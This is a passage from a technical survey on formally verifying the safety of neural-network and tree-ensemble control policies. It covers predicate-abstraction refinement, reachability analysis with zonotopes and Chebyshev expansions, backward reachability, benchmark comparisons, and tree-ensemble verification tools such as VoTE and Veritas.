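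### What the loop proved

Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on 27 policies for the Blocksworld, 8-puzzle and Transport problems, with the usual limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. They left out Racetrack because plain enumeration solves it. With witness splitting, the loop proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. The table gives each policy's result and time in seconds.

| problem | 16 units per layer | 32 units | 64 units |
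|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 9 | safe, 13 | safe, 82 |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 255 | safe, 281 | safe, 5,934 |
| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 29,156 | open | open |
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs | unsafe, 281 | safe, 39,868 | safe, 42,286 |
| 4 blocks, with costs | safe, 370 | safe, 604 | safe, 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | safe, 2,413 | safe, 1,324 | open |
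| 8 blocks, with costs | unsafe, 169 | open | open |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | unsafe, 8,039 | open | open |
| Transport | unsafe, 1.3 | unsafe, 64 | unsafe, 1.4 |

Both the number of predicates and the size of the network limit the method. For four blocks with costs, the three proofs needed almost the same number of predicates (26, 26 and 29), but the proof for the largest network took 68 times as long as the proof for the smallest, so the extra time must come mainly from harder network queries. Verifying the largest eight-block policy that ignores costs completed only five rounds in 12 hours. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, although the two 8-puzzle proofs used 123 and 128 and each took more than 11 hours.

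Most false alarms came from the dynamics. In the 8-puzzle proof with 32 units per layer, the policy was the cause in only 14 of the 72 rounds, partly because the loop starts with no predicates and first has to learn the basic structure of the problem. In Transport, by contrast, the policy was the cause in 20 of 22 rounds for the network with 32 units per layer, probably because the quick check kept testing the wrong start states before it reached one from which the policy really was unsafe.

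Concretisation exclusion solved 17 policies, three fewer than witness splitting. It was faster on 11 of them, mostly easier ones.

The comparison with nuXmv covered six of its methods. nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, so the researchers encoded each network as ordinary constraints. Five of the six methods can prove safety in principle, but none did so for any policy. One of those five, nuXmv's own version of predicate abstraction with refinement, did not finish on any policy. Results on the unsafe policies were mixed.

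| unsafe policy | steps to an unsafe state | witness splitting, seconds | fastest nuXmv method, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs, 16 | 2 | 281 | 17 |
| 8 blocks, with costs, 16 | 2 | 169 | 8 |
| 8-puzzle, with costs, 16 | 4 | 8,039 | 811 |
| Transport, 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 246 |
| Transport, 32 | 1 | 64 | 1,500 |
| Transport, 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 16 |

The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the loop and how much from Marabou. In the decision-tree experiments in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, nuXmv's predicate abstraction again solved none of the problems, but nuXmv's other methods were more competitive.

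### Choosing better predicates

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable that differs between the two states, even if the network hardly uses that variable. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to keep only the variables that matter to the decision. They adapted VeriX, a method that explains a network's output by finding which parts of the input it depends on.

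The method starts at the witness w and moves some variables part of the way towards s. A set of variables is irrelevant if the policy's choice stays the same however far each of them moves, up to a fraction ε (between 0 and 1) of its distance to s, while the other variables keep their values from w. The verifier builds this set one variable at a time, starting with those that affect the network's scores least. For each variable, it uses Marabou to check whether the choice is still guaranteed to stay the same when that variable can move too. If so, the variable joins the set. Otherwise, it counts as relevant.

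When ε is too small, the choice never changes and no variable is relevant. A binary search therefore looks for the smallest ε that gives at least one relevant variable, and the verifier adds predicates only for the variables that are relevant at that ε. In the example with x = 1 and y = 4 in w, and x = 2 and y = 9 in s, if the network ignored y, the verifier would add the predicate x > 1 and no predicate for y.

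Vinzent and colleagues also varied where to split. Suppose the witness in the running example is 0 and the policy disagrees at 2. Splitting at the witness gives {0} and {1, 2}. Splitting halfway between the two gives {0, 1} and {2}, which matches the policy exactly. A third option uses ε to estimate where the choice changes. If x can take real values, the policy switches from "go" to "back" at 1.4, which is 0.7 of the way from 0 to 2, so this option also gives {0, 1} and {2}.

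They compared seven combinations of these choices on 18 Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies, running each combination ten times with different random seeds. At least one combination solved 16 of the 18.

| variables that get a predicate | policies on which this was fastest |
|---|---|
| relevant variables only | 7 |
| all that differ | 5 |
| only the one that affects the scores most | 3 |
| a random selection, split at a random point | 1 |

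On nine policies, all seven combinations, including the random one, had average times of the same order of magnitude as the best. Splitting at the witness did better overall than the more elaborate options. With all variables selected, it beat the halfway split on 11 policies.

Selecting variables reduced the number of predicates added because of the policy, as intended, but the loop added more predicates to deal with the dynamics. For the smallest six-block policy that ignores costs, the average number of these policy-related predicates fell from 18 to 10, but the total number of predicates stayed at 38 and the average number of rounds rose from 21 to 30. Vinzent and colleagues called the results largely inconclusive and suspected that the benchmarks were too small for the choice of predicates to matter much.

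Luck also affects the loop, because different seeds lead to different false alarms and different witnesses. In the repeated runs, each combination had a standard deviation of the same order of magnitude as its average time on at least eight policies. The earlier experiment left the eight-block policy with 32 units per layer that ignores costs unresolved. The same method proved it safe in the repeated runs, but its average time, with each timeout counted as 24 hours, implies that only one run in ten succeeded. For the six-block policy with costs and 32 units per layer, the earlier experiment reported 1,324 seconds, while the average over ten runs was about 32,000 seconds. The small differences between methods in the earlier experiment may therefore be due to chance.

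Later work has kept the simpler approach. Vinzent and colleagues extended the loop to probabilities in 2026 and still refined individual paths with weakest preconditions and witness splitting, but they started with the unsafe condition as the only predicate.

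## Following continuous motion over many steps

The policies in the previous sections pick from a short list of actions. A policy for a physical system usually outputs real numbers, such as a steering angle or the torque on a joint, and the state consists of real numbers too. The verifier therefore can't run one test per action or rely on a finite number of states to make refinement end. Most verifiers for such systems use reachability analysis instead of a region graph. They follow a single set of states forward from the start and enlarge it wherever they can't compute it exactly.

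### The basic loop

Akinwande and colleagues write one step of such a system as

x′ = x + δ(F(x) + Bu(x) + ε).

Here δ is the length of the time step, F describes how the system moves without control, u(x) is the network's output, and the matrix B describes how the controls act on each state variable. The disturbance ε can take any value in a known set. The verifier works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every start state.
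2. Bound the network's outputs over the current set.
3. Use these bounds to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe region. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set.

If the current set contains every state the system can occupy now, the next set contains every state it can occupy one step later. By induction, the system stays safe for as long as none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region. An overlap does not prove that the system can become unsafe, because the sets may also include states the system cannot reach. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier needs a set that lies entirely inside the goal region.

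Unlike a region graph, the result normally covers only a fixed number of steps, but it covers all later steps if one set fits inside an earlier one. For example, if the set at step 12 lies inside the set at step 5, then every successor of a state in sets 0 to 11 also lies in one of those sets, so their union is an inductive invariant.

### Two ways the error grows

In the system x′ = x + u with the policy u = −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x. If x starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the true set halves at every step and has a radius of about 0.001 after ten steps. A verifier that bounds x and u separately computes the exact ranges [−1, 1] for x and [−0.5, 0.5] for u. Adding these ranges gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide because the addition ignores the correlation between the state and the control. The sum reaches 1.5 only if x is 1 and u is 0.5, but the policy outputs −0.5 when x is 1. The computed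 radius grows by half at every step and reaches 57.7 after ten.

The remedy is to bound the next state directly. Suppose a network computes the same policy as u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], both units are undecided. The linear relaxation described earlier gives u ≤ ¼(1 − x) − ½αx, where α is the adjustable slope of the lower line. Adding x gives

x′ ≤ ¼ + (¾ − ½α)x,

which is at most 1 − ½α. The lower bound is symmetric.

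| how the verifier bounds x + u | change in radius per step | radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| x and u separately | × 1.5 | 57.7 |
| together, α = 0 | × 1 | 1 |
| together, α = ½ | × 0.75 | 0.056 |
| together, α = 1 | × 0.5 | 0.001 |

With α = 0, the bound on the control alone is exact, but the bound on the next state never shrinks. With α = 1, the control bound is twice as large as necessary and the next state's bound is exact. A verifier should therefore tune its slopes for the next state, which requires a method that can handle the network and the dynamics in one calculation.

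The second kind of error comes from the shape of the set. Suppose the state has two coordinates and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. A square of states stays the same size, but after one step it is tilted. If the verifier stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes, it must enclose the tilted square in a new box whose sides are √2 times as long. The next step rotates this larger box. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the verifier's box has sides 16 times as long. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs even when the bounds on each step are exact.

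### Shapes that turn with the motion

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, called generators. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ

with each factor β between −1 and 1. A square with half-width 1, for example, has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate a zonotope, the verifier rotates its centre and generators, which loses nothing. The same goes for any other linear map. To add a disturbance, it appends more generators.

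Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each coordinate also affects the rotating system at every step. Starting from a half-width of 1, boxes reach a half-width of 19.6 after eight steps. The zonotope is still exact and fits inside a box of half-width 1.97. It has 18 generators, two from the start and two from each step. Because their number grows with every step, tools regularly replace some of the generators with a box that encloses their combined effect, which brings back a little of the wrapping error.

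Applying a ReLU to a zonotope can produce a set that is not a zonotope, so the verifier must enclose the result in a zonotope that may be larger. Star sets restrict the factors with linear inequalities instead of fixed ranges. This lets a verifier split a star exactly where a unit switches on and follow the two parts separately, but each unit that is on for only part of a star can double the number of stars.

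Hybrid zonotopes hold all these parts in a single object. Some of their factors can take only the values −1 and 1, and linear equations constrain the factors. Zhang and Xu (2026) applied them to networks that carry memory from one step to the next in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each undecided ReLU adds one two-valued factor, four ordinary generators and three equations. Checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region means solving a mixed-integer program.

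To limit computation, Zhang and Xu set a maximum number of two-valued factors. The linear relaxation of an undecided ReLU with input range [l, u] fills a triangle of area −lu/2. Their method ranks the undecided units from all layers and time steps by this area, represents the highest-ranked ones exactly and relaxes the rest. Raising the maximum can shrink the set but never enlarge it, and the set is exact when the maximum covers every undecided unit.

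The main example is a small test that follows two carts, connected by springs and dampers, for five steps. One network with four memory units models the carts, and another with eight models the controller. By the fifth step, nine units were undecided, which allows up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Limiting the undecided units to two reduced this to at most four combinations but made the sets visibly larger.

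The sets are exact only for the network that models the carts. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT* that a proof about a model learned from data doesn't carry over to the real dynamics if the model only approximates them. A proof about the real carts would also need a bound on the model's error, which the verifier could add as a disturbance.

### Dynamics that curve

Physical systems contain sines, products and other curved functions, so the verifier has to bound the dynamics as well as the network. OVERT first splits a formula into simple parts. The formula sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

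v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃.

The third part is already linear. For the others, OVERT computes upper and lower bounds made of several straight pieces. For products, it also shifts both factors to make them positive and rewrites xy as exp(log x + log y).

Where a function f curves upwards, chords give an upper bound, as they do for smooth activations. Sidrane and colleagues place the break points so that the area between the chords and the function is as small as possible. This happens when the slope of f at each break point equals the slope of the line through its two neighbours:

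f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

For f(x) = x², the condition simplifies to 2xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁, so the points are evenly spaced. The largest gap between a chord and x² is a quarter of the squared width of the piece, so doubling the number of pieces divides the gap by four. A numerical error in placing the points makes the bound looser but still valid, because every chord lies above the curve. OVERT also shifts each bound outwards slightly to allow for rounding errors.

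After this step, the dynamics and the ReLU network are both piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can handle them together. This preserves the correlation between state and control but has the usual drawbacks of mixed-integer encodings. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, introduces CLIPPER, a tool that starts from similar piecewise bounds and encloses each function between two planes with adjustable slopes. It can then pass linear bounds through the network and the dynamics together on a GPU.

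A verifier can bound a product as a whole or one factor at a time. In a simple car model called Unicycle, the position changes by the speed times the cosine or sine of the heading. Akinwande and colleagues computed the set at step 15 in 12 seconds when they bounded each product as a whole. When they bounded the factors separately and combined the results, the set had less than a third of the volume but took 88 seconds to compute.

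Polynomial zonotopes are another way to follow curves. They multiply their generators by powers and products of shared factors as well as by the factors themselves. With one factor β between −1 and 1, a polynomial zonotope can represent the curve x = β, y = β² exactly. If a later step computes y − x², the result is 0 everywhere on the curve. A box that contains the curve has x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1, and these ranges only bound y − x² between −1 and 1.

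Taylor models store similar information. They express each state variable as a polynomial in the start state, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. In both representations, the number of terms grows with every multiplication, so tools have to move some of them into the error. Curved sets are also harder than boxes or zonotopes to compare with the unsafe region.

Functions such as sine and the sigmoid are not polynomials, so the verifier replaces them with a polynomial and an error bound. The usual choice is a Taylor expansion, which is most accurate at the centre of the set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this can fail badly on wide sets. Their simplest example is

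1/(1 + 25x²) = 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …

on [−1, 1]. At x = 1, each term is 25 times as large as the one before, so adding terms makes the approximation worse. A Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is about 30 million times wider than the function's true range. A Chebyshev expansion, which spreads its accuracy over the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range at the same degree.

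The limit on a Taylor series comes from points in the complex plane where the function is infinite. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is smooth for real x but infinite at x = ±0.2i, so its Taylor series about 0 converges only for |x| < 0.2. Sigmoid gates, which some controllers use to blend two modes of behaviour, have the same problem. The gate 1/(1 + exp(−x/τ)) is infinite at x = ±πτi. With τ = 0.1, a Taylor series centred on the switching point fails beyond about 0.31 on either side, whatever its degree. Xie and Alanwar prove that the width a Chebyshev expansion can cover has no such limit and grows in proportion to the degree.

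In closed-loop tests, changing the expansion was enough to prove some specifications that the Taylor version left undecided. Every tool that entered the nonlinear category of the ARCH-COMP verification competition in the previous five years used Taylor expansions. For polynomial dynamics the choice makes no difference, because the verifier doesn't have to replace any part of the dynamics with an expansion. The two versions gave identical results in 280 paired runs on two standard polynomial systems.

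### Bounding several steps at once

All these shapes limit how much information the verifier loses when it stores a set. The verifier can also lose less by storing sets less often. In step-by-step analysis, it computes a box after each step and uses it as the start of the next. Symbolic analysis links several steps in one calculation and computes a box only at the end.

For the rotating square, symbolic analysis can combine all the rotations into one. Twenty steps turn the square by 900 degrees, which is equivalent to half a turn, so the final box is no larger than the first. Sidrane and colleagues mix the two methods. They might, for example, bound 5 steps together, then 10, then 5, and compute a new box after each group.

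| method | boxes that restart the calculation | growth in side length over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| step by step | after every step | × 1,024 |
| groups of 5, 10 and 5 steps | after steps 5, 15 and 20 | × 2 |
| symbolic | after step 20 only | none |

The first and last groups end with the square tilted by 45 degrees, and each adds a factor of √2. The middle group ends with the square upright, so it adds no factor. In a real system, long groups can exceed the solver's limits for the same reason that long unrolled queries do.

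Symbolic analysis still needs a box for every step when the dynamics are nonlinear. To bound sin θ at step 7, the verifier needs the range of θ at step 7. OVERT and CLIPPER obtain these ranges from a quick step-by-step pass. If the ranges are very wide, the bounds on the dynamics are loose, which makes the symbolic result less precise.

The invariant argument also needs more care here, because a symbolic set at step 12 contains the states reached from the start of its group but gives no information about unreachable states in the intermediate boxes. The system stays within the computed sets if the last set of a group fits inside the set from which that group began.

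A verifier can skip the final box if it only needs to check whether the system can become unsafe. It adds the unsafe region to the query and searches for a start state that leads there. After one rotation, the square with half-width 1 contains the points where |x| + |y| ≤ √2. The box around it extends to 1.41 along each axis, so it overlaps an unsafe region where x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. A direct query finds no solution, because |x| + |y| is at least 2 throughout that region. Sidrane and colleagues note that such queries prove more properties, while explicit sets keep long runs tractable and show how the system develops.

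Nath and colleagues bound the whole run in one symbolic calculation. Its inputs are the start state and a separate disturbance for each step. The planned path is fixed, and the controller receives only the differences between the current state and the next few points on the path, which keeps each copy of the network small.

### Splitting the set

Smaller sets give tighter bounds, so a verifier can divide the start set into cells and follow each one separately. Suppose it cuts each side of the rotating square from the earlier example into m parts and computes a new box at every step. After eight steps, each cell's box is 16 times as wide as the cell, but the centres of the cells are back where they began. Together, the boxes span 1 + 15/m times the original side.

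| cuts | cells | combined side length after eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 16 |
| each side in 2 | 4 | 8.5 |
| each side in 4 | 16 | 4.75 |
| each side in 16 | 256 | 1.94 |

A zonotope gives the exact result here without any splitting. As with a network's inputs, splitting works best when there are few variables. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, halving every range produces 4,096 cells.

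CLIPPER can split later sets as well as the start set. If the set at step 15 covers a wide range of headings, the tool can divide it there, where the bounds on sine and cosine are loose. It scores every possible split, including splits on single ReLU units, by how strongly the final bound depends on the quantity it divides, and picks the split with the highest score. Each new cell needs its own ranges for the later steps, so the tool repeats the step-by-step pass from that point.

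Akinwande and colleagues compared the two kinds of splitting with a budget of 96 cells. On the Unicycle model, splitting later sets reduced the final volume by a factor of 1.4 and took 108 seconds instead of 86. On a model of a rotating aircraft, it reduced the volume by a factor of 1.7 and took 2,619 seconds instead of 2,272.

### What happens between the samples

A discrete-time proof covers the states at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, but the real system also passes through every state in between. A car that moves a metre per step could pass through a thin barrier without being inside it at any sampled time.

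The discrete model may also give the wrong state at the sampled times. Suppose x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value, so its true value after one second is e, about 2.72. The simplest discretisation, forward Euler, assumes the rate stays constant during each step. With ten steps of 0.1 seconds, it gives 1.1¹⁰, about 2.59. If values above 2.65 are unsafe, checking the discrete model over this second would miss that the real system becomes unsafe.

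Xie and Alanwar describe two additions that would extend their discrete-time proofs to continuous time. First, the verifier must bound the difference between the discrete step and the true motion over the whole current set, and add that bound to the next set. Second, it needs a set that contains every state the motion passes through during the step. Established methods for solving differential equations with guaranteed error bounds provide both the bound and the set. Xie and Alanwar use the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method instead of forward Euler, so the difference between the discrete step and the true motion shrinks with the fifth power of the step length, and halving the step divides it by about 32.

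### Working backwards from the target

A verifier can also start with the unsafe region and compute which states lead into it. If none of them is a start state, the system is safe. The same approach can show that a system reaches a goal, but the verifier then needs a different set of predecessors and must under-approximate it instead of over-approximating it.

Disturbances can give a state many successors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a "may" set, the states with at least one successor in the target, from a "must" set, the states whose successors all lie in the target.

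Suppose x′ = 0.5x + ε with ε between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is [−0.3, 0.3].

| set of predecessors | exact set | useful approximation | what it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| may enter | [−0.8, 0.8] | any set that contains it | states outside the approximation cannot enter the target next |
| must enter | [−0.4, 0.4] | any set inside it | states in the approximation will enter the target next |

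An over-approximation of the "may" set proves avoidance, because it includes every state from which the target is reachable. It can't prove arrival, because it includes states that can miss the target. For example, 0.7 is in the "may" set, but its successor can be as large as 0.45, which is outside the target. An over-approximation of the "must" set can't prove arrival either. If the verifier computed [−0.5, 0.5], it would include 0.45, whose successor can be 0.325, also outside the target. Without disturbances, each state has one successor and the two exact sets are the same, but proving avoidance still requires an over-approximation and proving arrival an under-approximation.

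To over-approximate the "may" set, FABRIC finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that could lead into the target, solving a mixed-integer program for each value. The location of these states is unknown at first, so FABRIC bounds the dynamics over the system's whole operating domain. The resulting box is usually much too large. FABRIC then uses this box as the new domain, where the bounds are tighter, and repeats the calculation until the box barely shrinks.

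The policy u = −0.5x from the start of this section shows the effect. With α = ½, the relaxation places x′ within 0.25r of 0.5x on the interval [−r, r]. For the target [−0.3, 0.3] and the domain [−10, 10], the first pass bounds |x| by 5.6. The next two passes tighten the bound to 3.4 and 2.3, and further passes bring it closer to 1.2. The exact bound is 0.6, so repetition removes most of the error but not all.

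Akinwande and colleagues tested this on three systems from the ARCH-COMP competition: TORA (a cart with an actuator), the Unicycle car, and Attitude (the rotating aircraft). They worked back five steps from each unsafe region. Repeating the calculation made the sets about 3.5 times smaller for the Unicycle and about 200 times smaller for Attitude. The final sets were more than 40 times smaller for the Unicycle and more than 2,900 times smaller for Attitude than those from HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool, and took less time to compute. HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit, which partly explains the difference.

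To find a set inside the "must" set, FABRIC chooses a candidate box and runs forward analysis from it. If the over-approximated successors all lie in the target, the box is inside the "must" set. The tool has three ways to choose the box. The first shrinks the over-approximated box towards its centre. The second samples points in that box, keeps those whose successors all lie in the target, and fits a large box inside their convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains them). The third looks for a large box that contains none of the failed samples. The second method usually found the largest set, but it took about an hour and a half for each Attitude controller.

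FABRIC follows the system forward for most of the run and works backward for the last few steps. The system avoids the unsafe region if no forward set overlaps that region and the last forward set overlaps no backward "may" set. It reaches the goal if the last forward set lies inside the "must" set. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controller on each system.

| system | forward steps + backward steps | forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe region |
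|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

One run of forward analysis checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. With both runs counted, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the Unicycle, but took twice as long on Attitude and nearly eight times as long on TORA. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand and left choosing the best division to future work.

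Zhang and Xu get both the forward and backward sets from one calculation. Their hybrid zonotope stores pairs of a start state and the state it leads to after a given number of steps. The end states of pairs that begin in the start region form the forward set, and the start states of pairs that end in the unsafe region form the backward set. They recommend the forward direction for proving safety, because the start region is normally much smaller than the whole domain. If the proof fails, the verifier can use the exact backward set, which contains every start state that leads to the unsafe region. Running the networks from any of these states gives a concrete violation. In the cart example, they used the backward set to find all the start states from which the cart enters a chosen unsafe region at the fifth state of the run.

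### Results on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP has a category for systems with neural network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from the 2025 edition. They discretised the dynamics with forward Euler, as the organisers recommend, and modified immrax and CROWN-Reach to work in discrete time. The results come from CLIPPER's own developers and may not match the tools' performance in continuous time.

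Four of the 12 specifications appear to be false, judging by sampled runs. On these, a tool counted as successful if it computed the reachable sets.

| tool | approach | problems solved, out of 12 | specifications proved, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | linear bounds on network and dynamics together, with splitting | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes for network and dynamics | 8 | 5 |
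| immrax | interval methods, with the network analysed separately | 7 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | mixed-integer programs | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | mixed-integer programs | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds on the network, with the dynamics analysed separately | 4 | 1 |

The two mixed-integer tools could attempt only four problems, mostly because the other controllers use activations besides ReLU. They solved all four, but CLIPPER was faster on each. The next table gives the times in seconds for the three tools that solved the most problems. A dash means the tool failed or its sets were too large, and an asterisk marks the false specifications.

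| problem | state variables | steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 |
| Attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 |
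| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – |

CORA computed the smallest final set on six problems, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. CLIPPER stores each set as a box, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping effect makes it slower on the Unicycle and Navigation problems, where the set turns with the vehicle. CLIPPER has to compensate with more splitting. CORA's zonotopes can turn with the set, but CORA needs more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. CORA failed on Attitude and Airplane, which have six and 12 state variables.

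None of the six tools solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem. The docking problem has only four state variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. Nath and colleagues computed safe sets for a quadcopter with 12 state variables, but only along one fixed path at a time and from a small box of start states.

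## Decision trees and hand-written programs as policies

A policy can also be a decision tree or a short program, which is often much easier to verify than a neural network. The region graph and the refinement loop work the same way for every kind of policy, and only the method for performing the one-step test changes.

### A single tree

A decision tree applies a yes-or-no test, such as x < 2, at each node until it reaches a leaf that names an action. If every test compares one variable with a constant, the states that reach a given leaf form a box. To check whether the policy can pick an action in a region, the verifier intersects the region with each of that action's leaves. To check whether the action can then move the system to a target region in one step, it adds the guard, the update and the target region, which gives one small problem per leaf.

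The running example's policy can be written as the tree "if x < 2, go, otherwise back", which matches the network at all 11 states. No state in the middle region {3, …, 6} reaches the "go" leaf, so a single comparison rules out the crossing into the high region. Verifying this for the network required a linear relaxation and a split between 4 and 5.

A decision tree that divides the state space into boxes can represent some rules more easily than others. For example, a tree that must choose "go" whenever x < y can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase of many small boxes.

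### Why many trees are hard again

Single trees tend to fit their training data too closely, so practitioners often combine several. Each leaf holds a number, and the ensemble adds up one number from each tree. A random forest trains its trees on random subsets of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. An ensemble policy has a set of trees for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

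In the running example, these three trees can supply the score of "go" minus the score of "back":

| test | value if true | value if false |
|---|---|---|
| x < 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x < 5 | 1 | −2 |
| x < 6 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 at states 0 and 1, −4 at state 5, and −1 at every other state, so the policy is the same as before. But no single leaf now determines the action. With B trees of depth d, there are up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves.

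Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input makes the sum of a tree ensemble's outputs positive is NP-complete. Like the proof for ReLU networks, theirs encodes 3SAT formulas. Each of the m clauses becomes one small tree, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and −m if it fails. The total is m if all the clauses hold, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause fails. The three clauses used earlier give a total of 3 when a, b and c are true and d is false. If b becomes false, the second clause fails and the total drops to −1. The trees test whether an input is above 0.5, so every real number counts as true or false, and the proof doesn't need the extra units that the ReLU construction used to force each input to 0 or 1.

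### Bounding an ensemble

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) introduced VoTE, which tries a fast bound before an exact method. The fast bound sums the largest reachable leaf value from each tree. In the middle region, the leaf for x < 2 is unreachable, so the bound is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which does not exclude "go".

The bound remains valid after a final processing step only if that step preserves order, as dividing by the number of trees does. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, does not preserve order in the sense that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's proof requires, although they count it as a step that does. Raising one action's score lowers the probabilities of the others. A verifier can avoid this problem by comparing the totals before softmax, because softmax never changes which action ranks first.

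VoTE's exact method goes through the trees one at a time, narrows the box at each leaf, and drops a combination of leaves as soon as its box is empty. In the middle region, the last two trees have four combinations. The one that totals 2 requires x < 5 and x ≥ 6, which is impossible. The other three total −1, −4 and −1, so the policy cannot pick "go" there.

This works well when the trees share variables, because many combinations then contradict each other. For a vehicle-collision problem with six inputs, VoTE checked a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 around 3,000 test points in 42 minutes. For images with 784 inputs, it could not list every combination for five trees of depth 10 in 72 hours. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the collision data to the training set, the trees grew fuller and the 42-minute check took almost 15 hours.

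Kantchelian and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer program with one 0-or-1 variable for each distinct threshold. Constraints rule out inconsistent settings of these variables. Since x < 2 implies x < 5, which implies x < 6, the three variables in the example have four possible settings rather than eight.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced Veritas, which searches the most promising combinations first. For each partial combination, it adds the leaf values chosen so far to the largest value in each remaining tree that is still compatible with the current box. No way of completing the combination can exceed this sum. In the middle region, the search goes like this:

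| leaves chosen so far | their total | best compatible values left | upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| x ≥ 2 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| x ≥ 2, x < 5 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| x ≥ 2, x ≥ 5 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Both remaining bounds are negative, so the search can exclude "go" without choosing a leaf in the third tree. If time runs out, the largest bound still on the list is a valid upper bound on the maximum. Veritas can also give less weight to the remaining trees, so that it reaches complete combinations sooner. Each complete combination gives a concrete input and a lower bound on the maximum.

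Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE, the leading earlier method, on thousands of random problems using tree ensembles of 25 to 500 trees. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often, and its upper bound was better every time. The ensembles were prediction models, not policies.

### Region graphs for tree ensembles

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* uses Veritas for the one-step test. Veritas accepts only boxes, but the test contains relations between variables, such as x′ = x + 3. The paper therefore adds trees that penalise the tested action whenever a relation fails.

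The penalty is the lowest total any action could have minus the highest. In the running example, if "back" always scores 0, the leaf values put every total between −4 and 4, so the penalty is −8. A penalised "go" then scores at most −4 and cannot beat any other action. For x′ = x + 3, with both variables between 0 and 10, 8 of the 121 pairs of values satisfy the relation, and the encoding adds one small penalty tree for each of the other 113. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a relation, but most relations involve only a few.

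Real-valued variables have infinitely many values, so the encoding uses the boxes between the ensemble's thresholds. Suppose the relation is y = x + 1, and the trees test x < 1.3 and y < 2.4. No point with x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4 satisfies the relation, so the encoding penalizes that box. It does not penalize a box that contains at least one valid point. This is exact for a single relation because the policy picks the same action everywhere in the box, including at the valid point.

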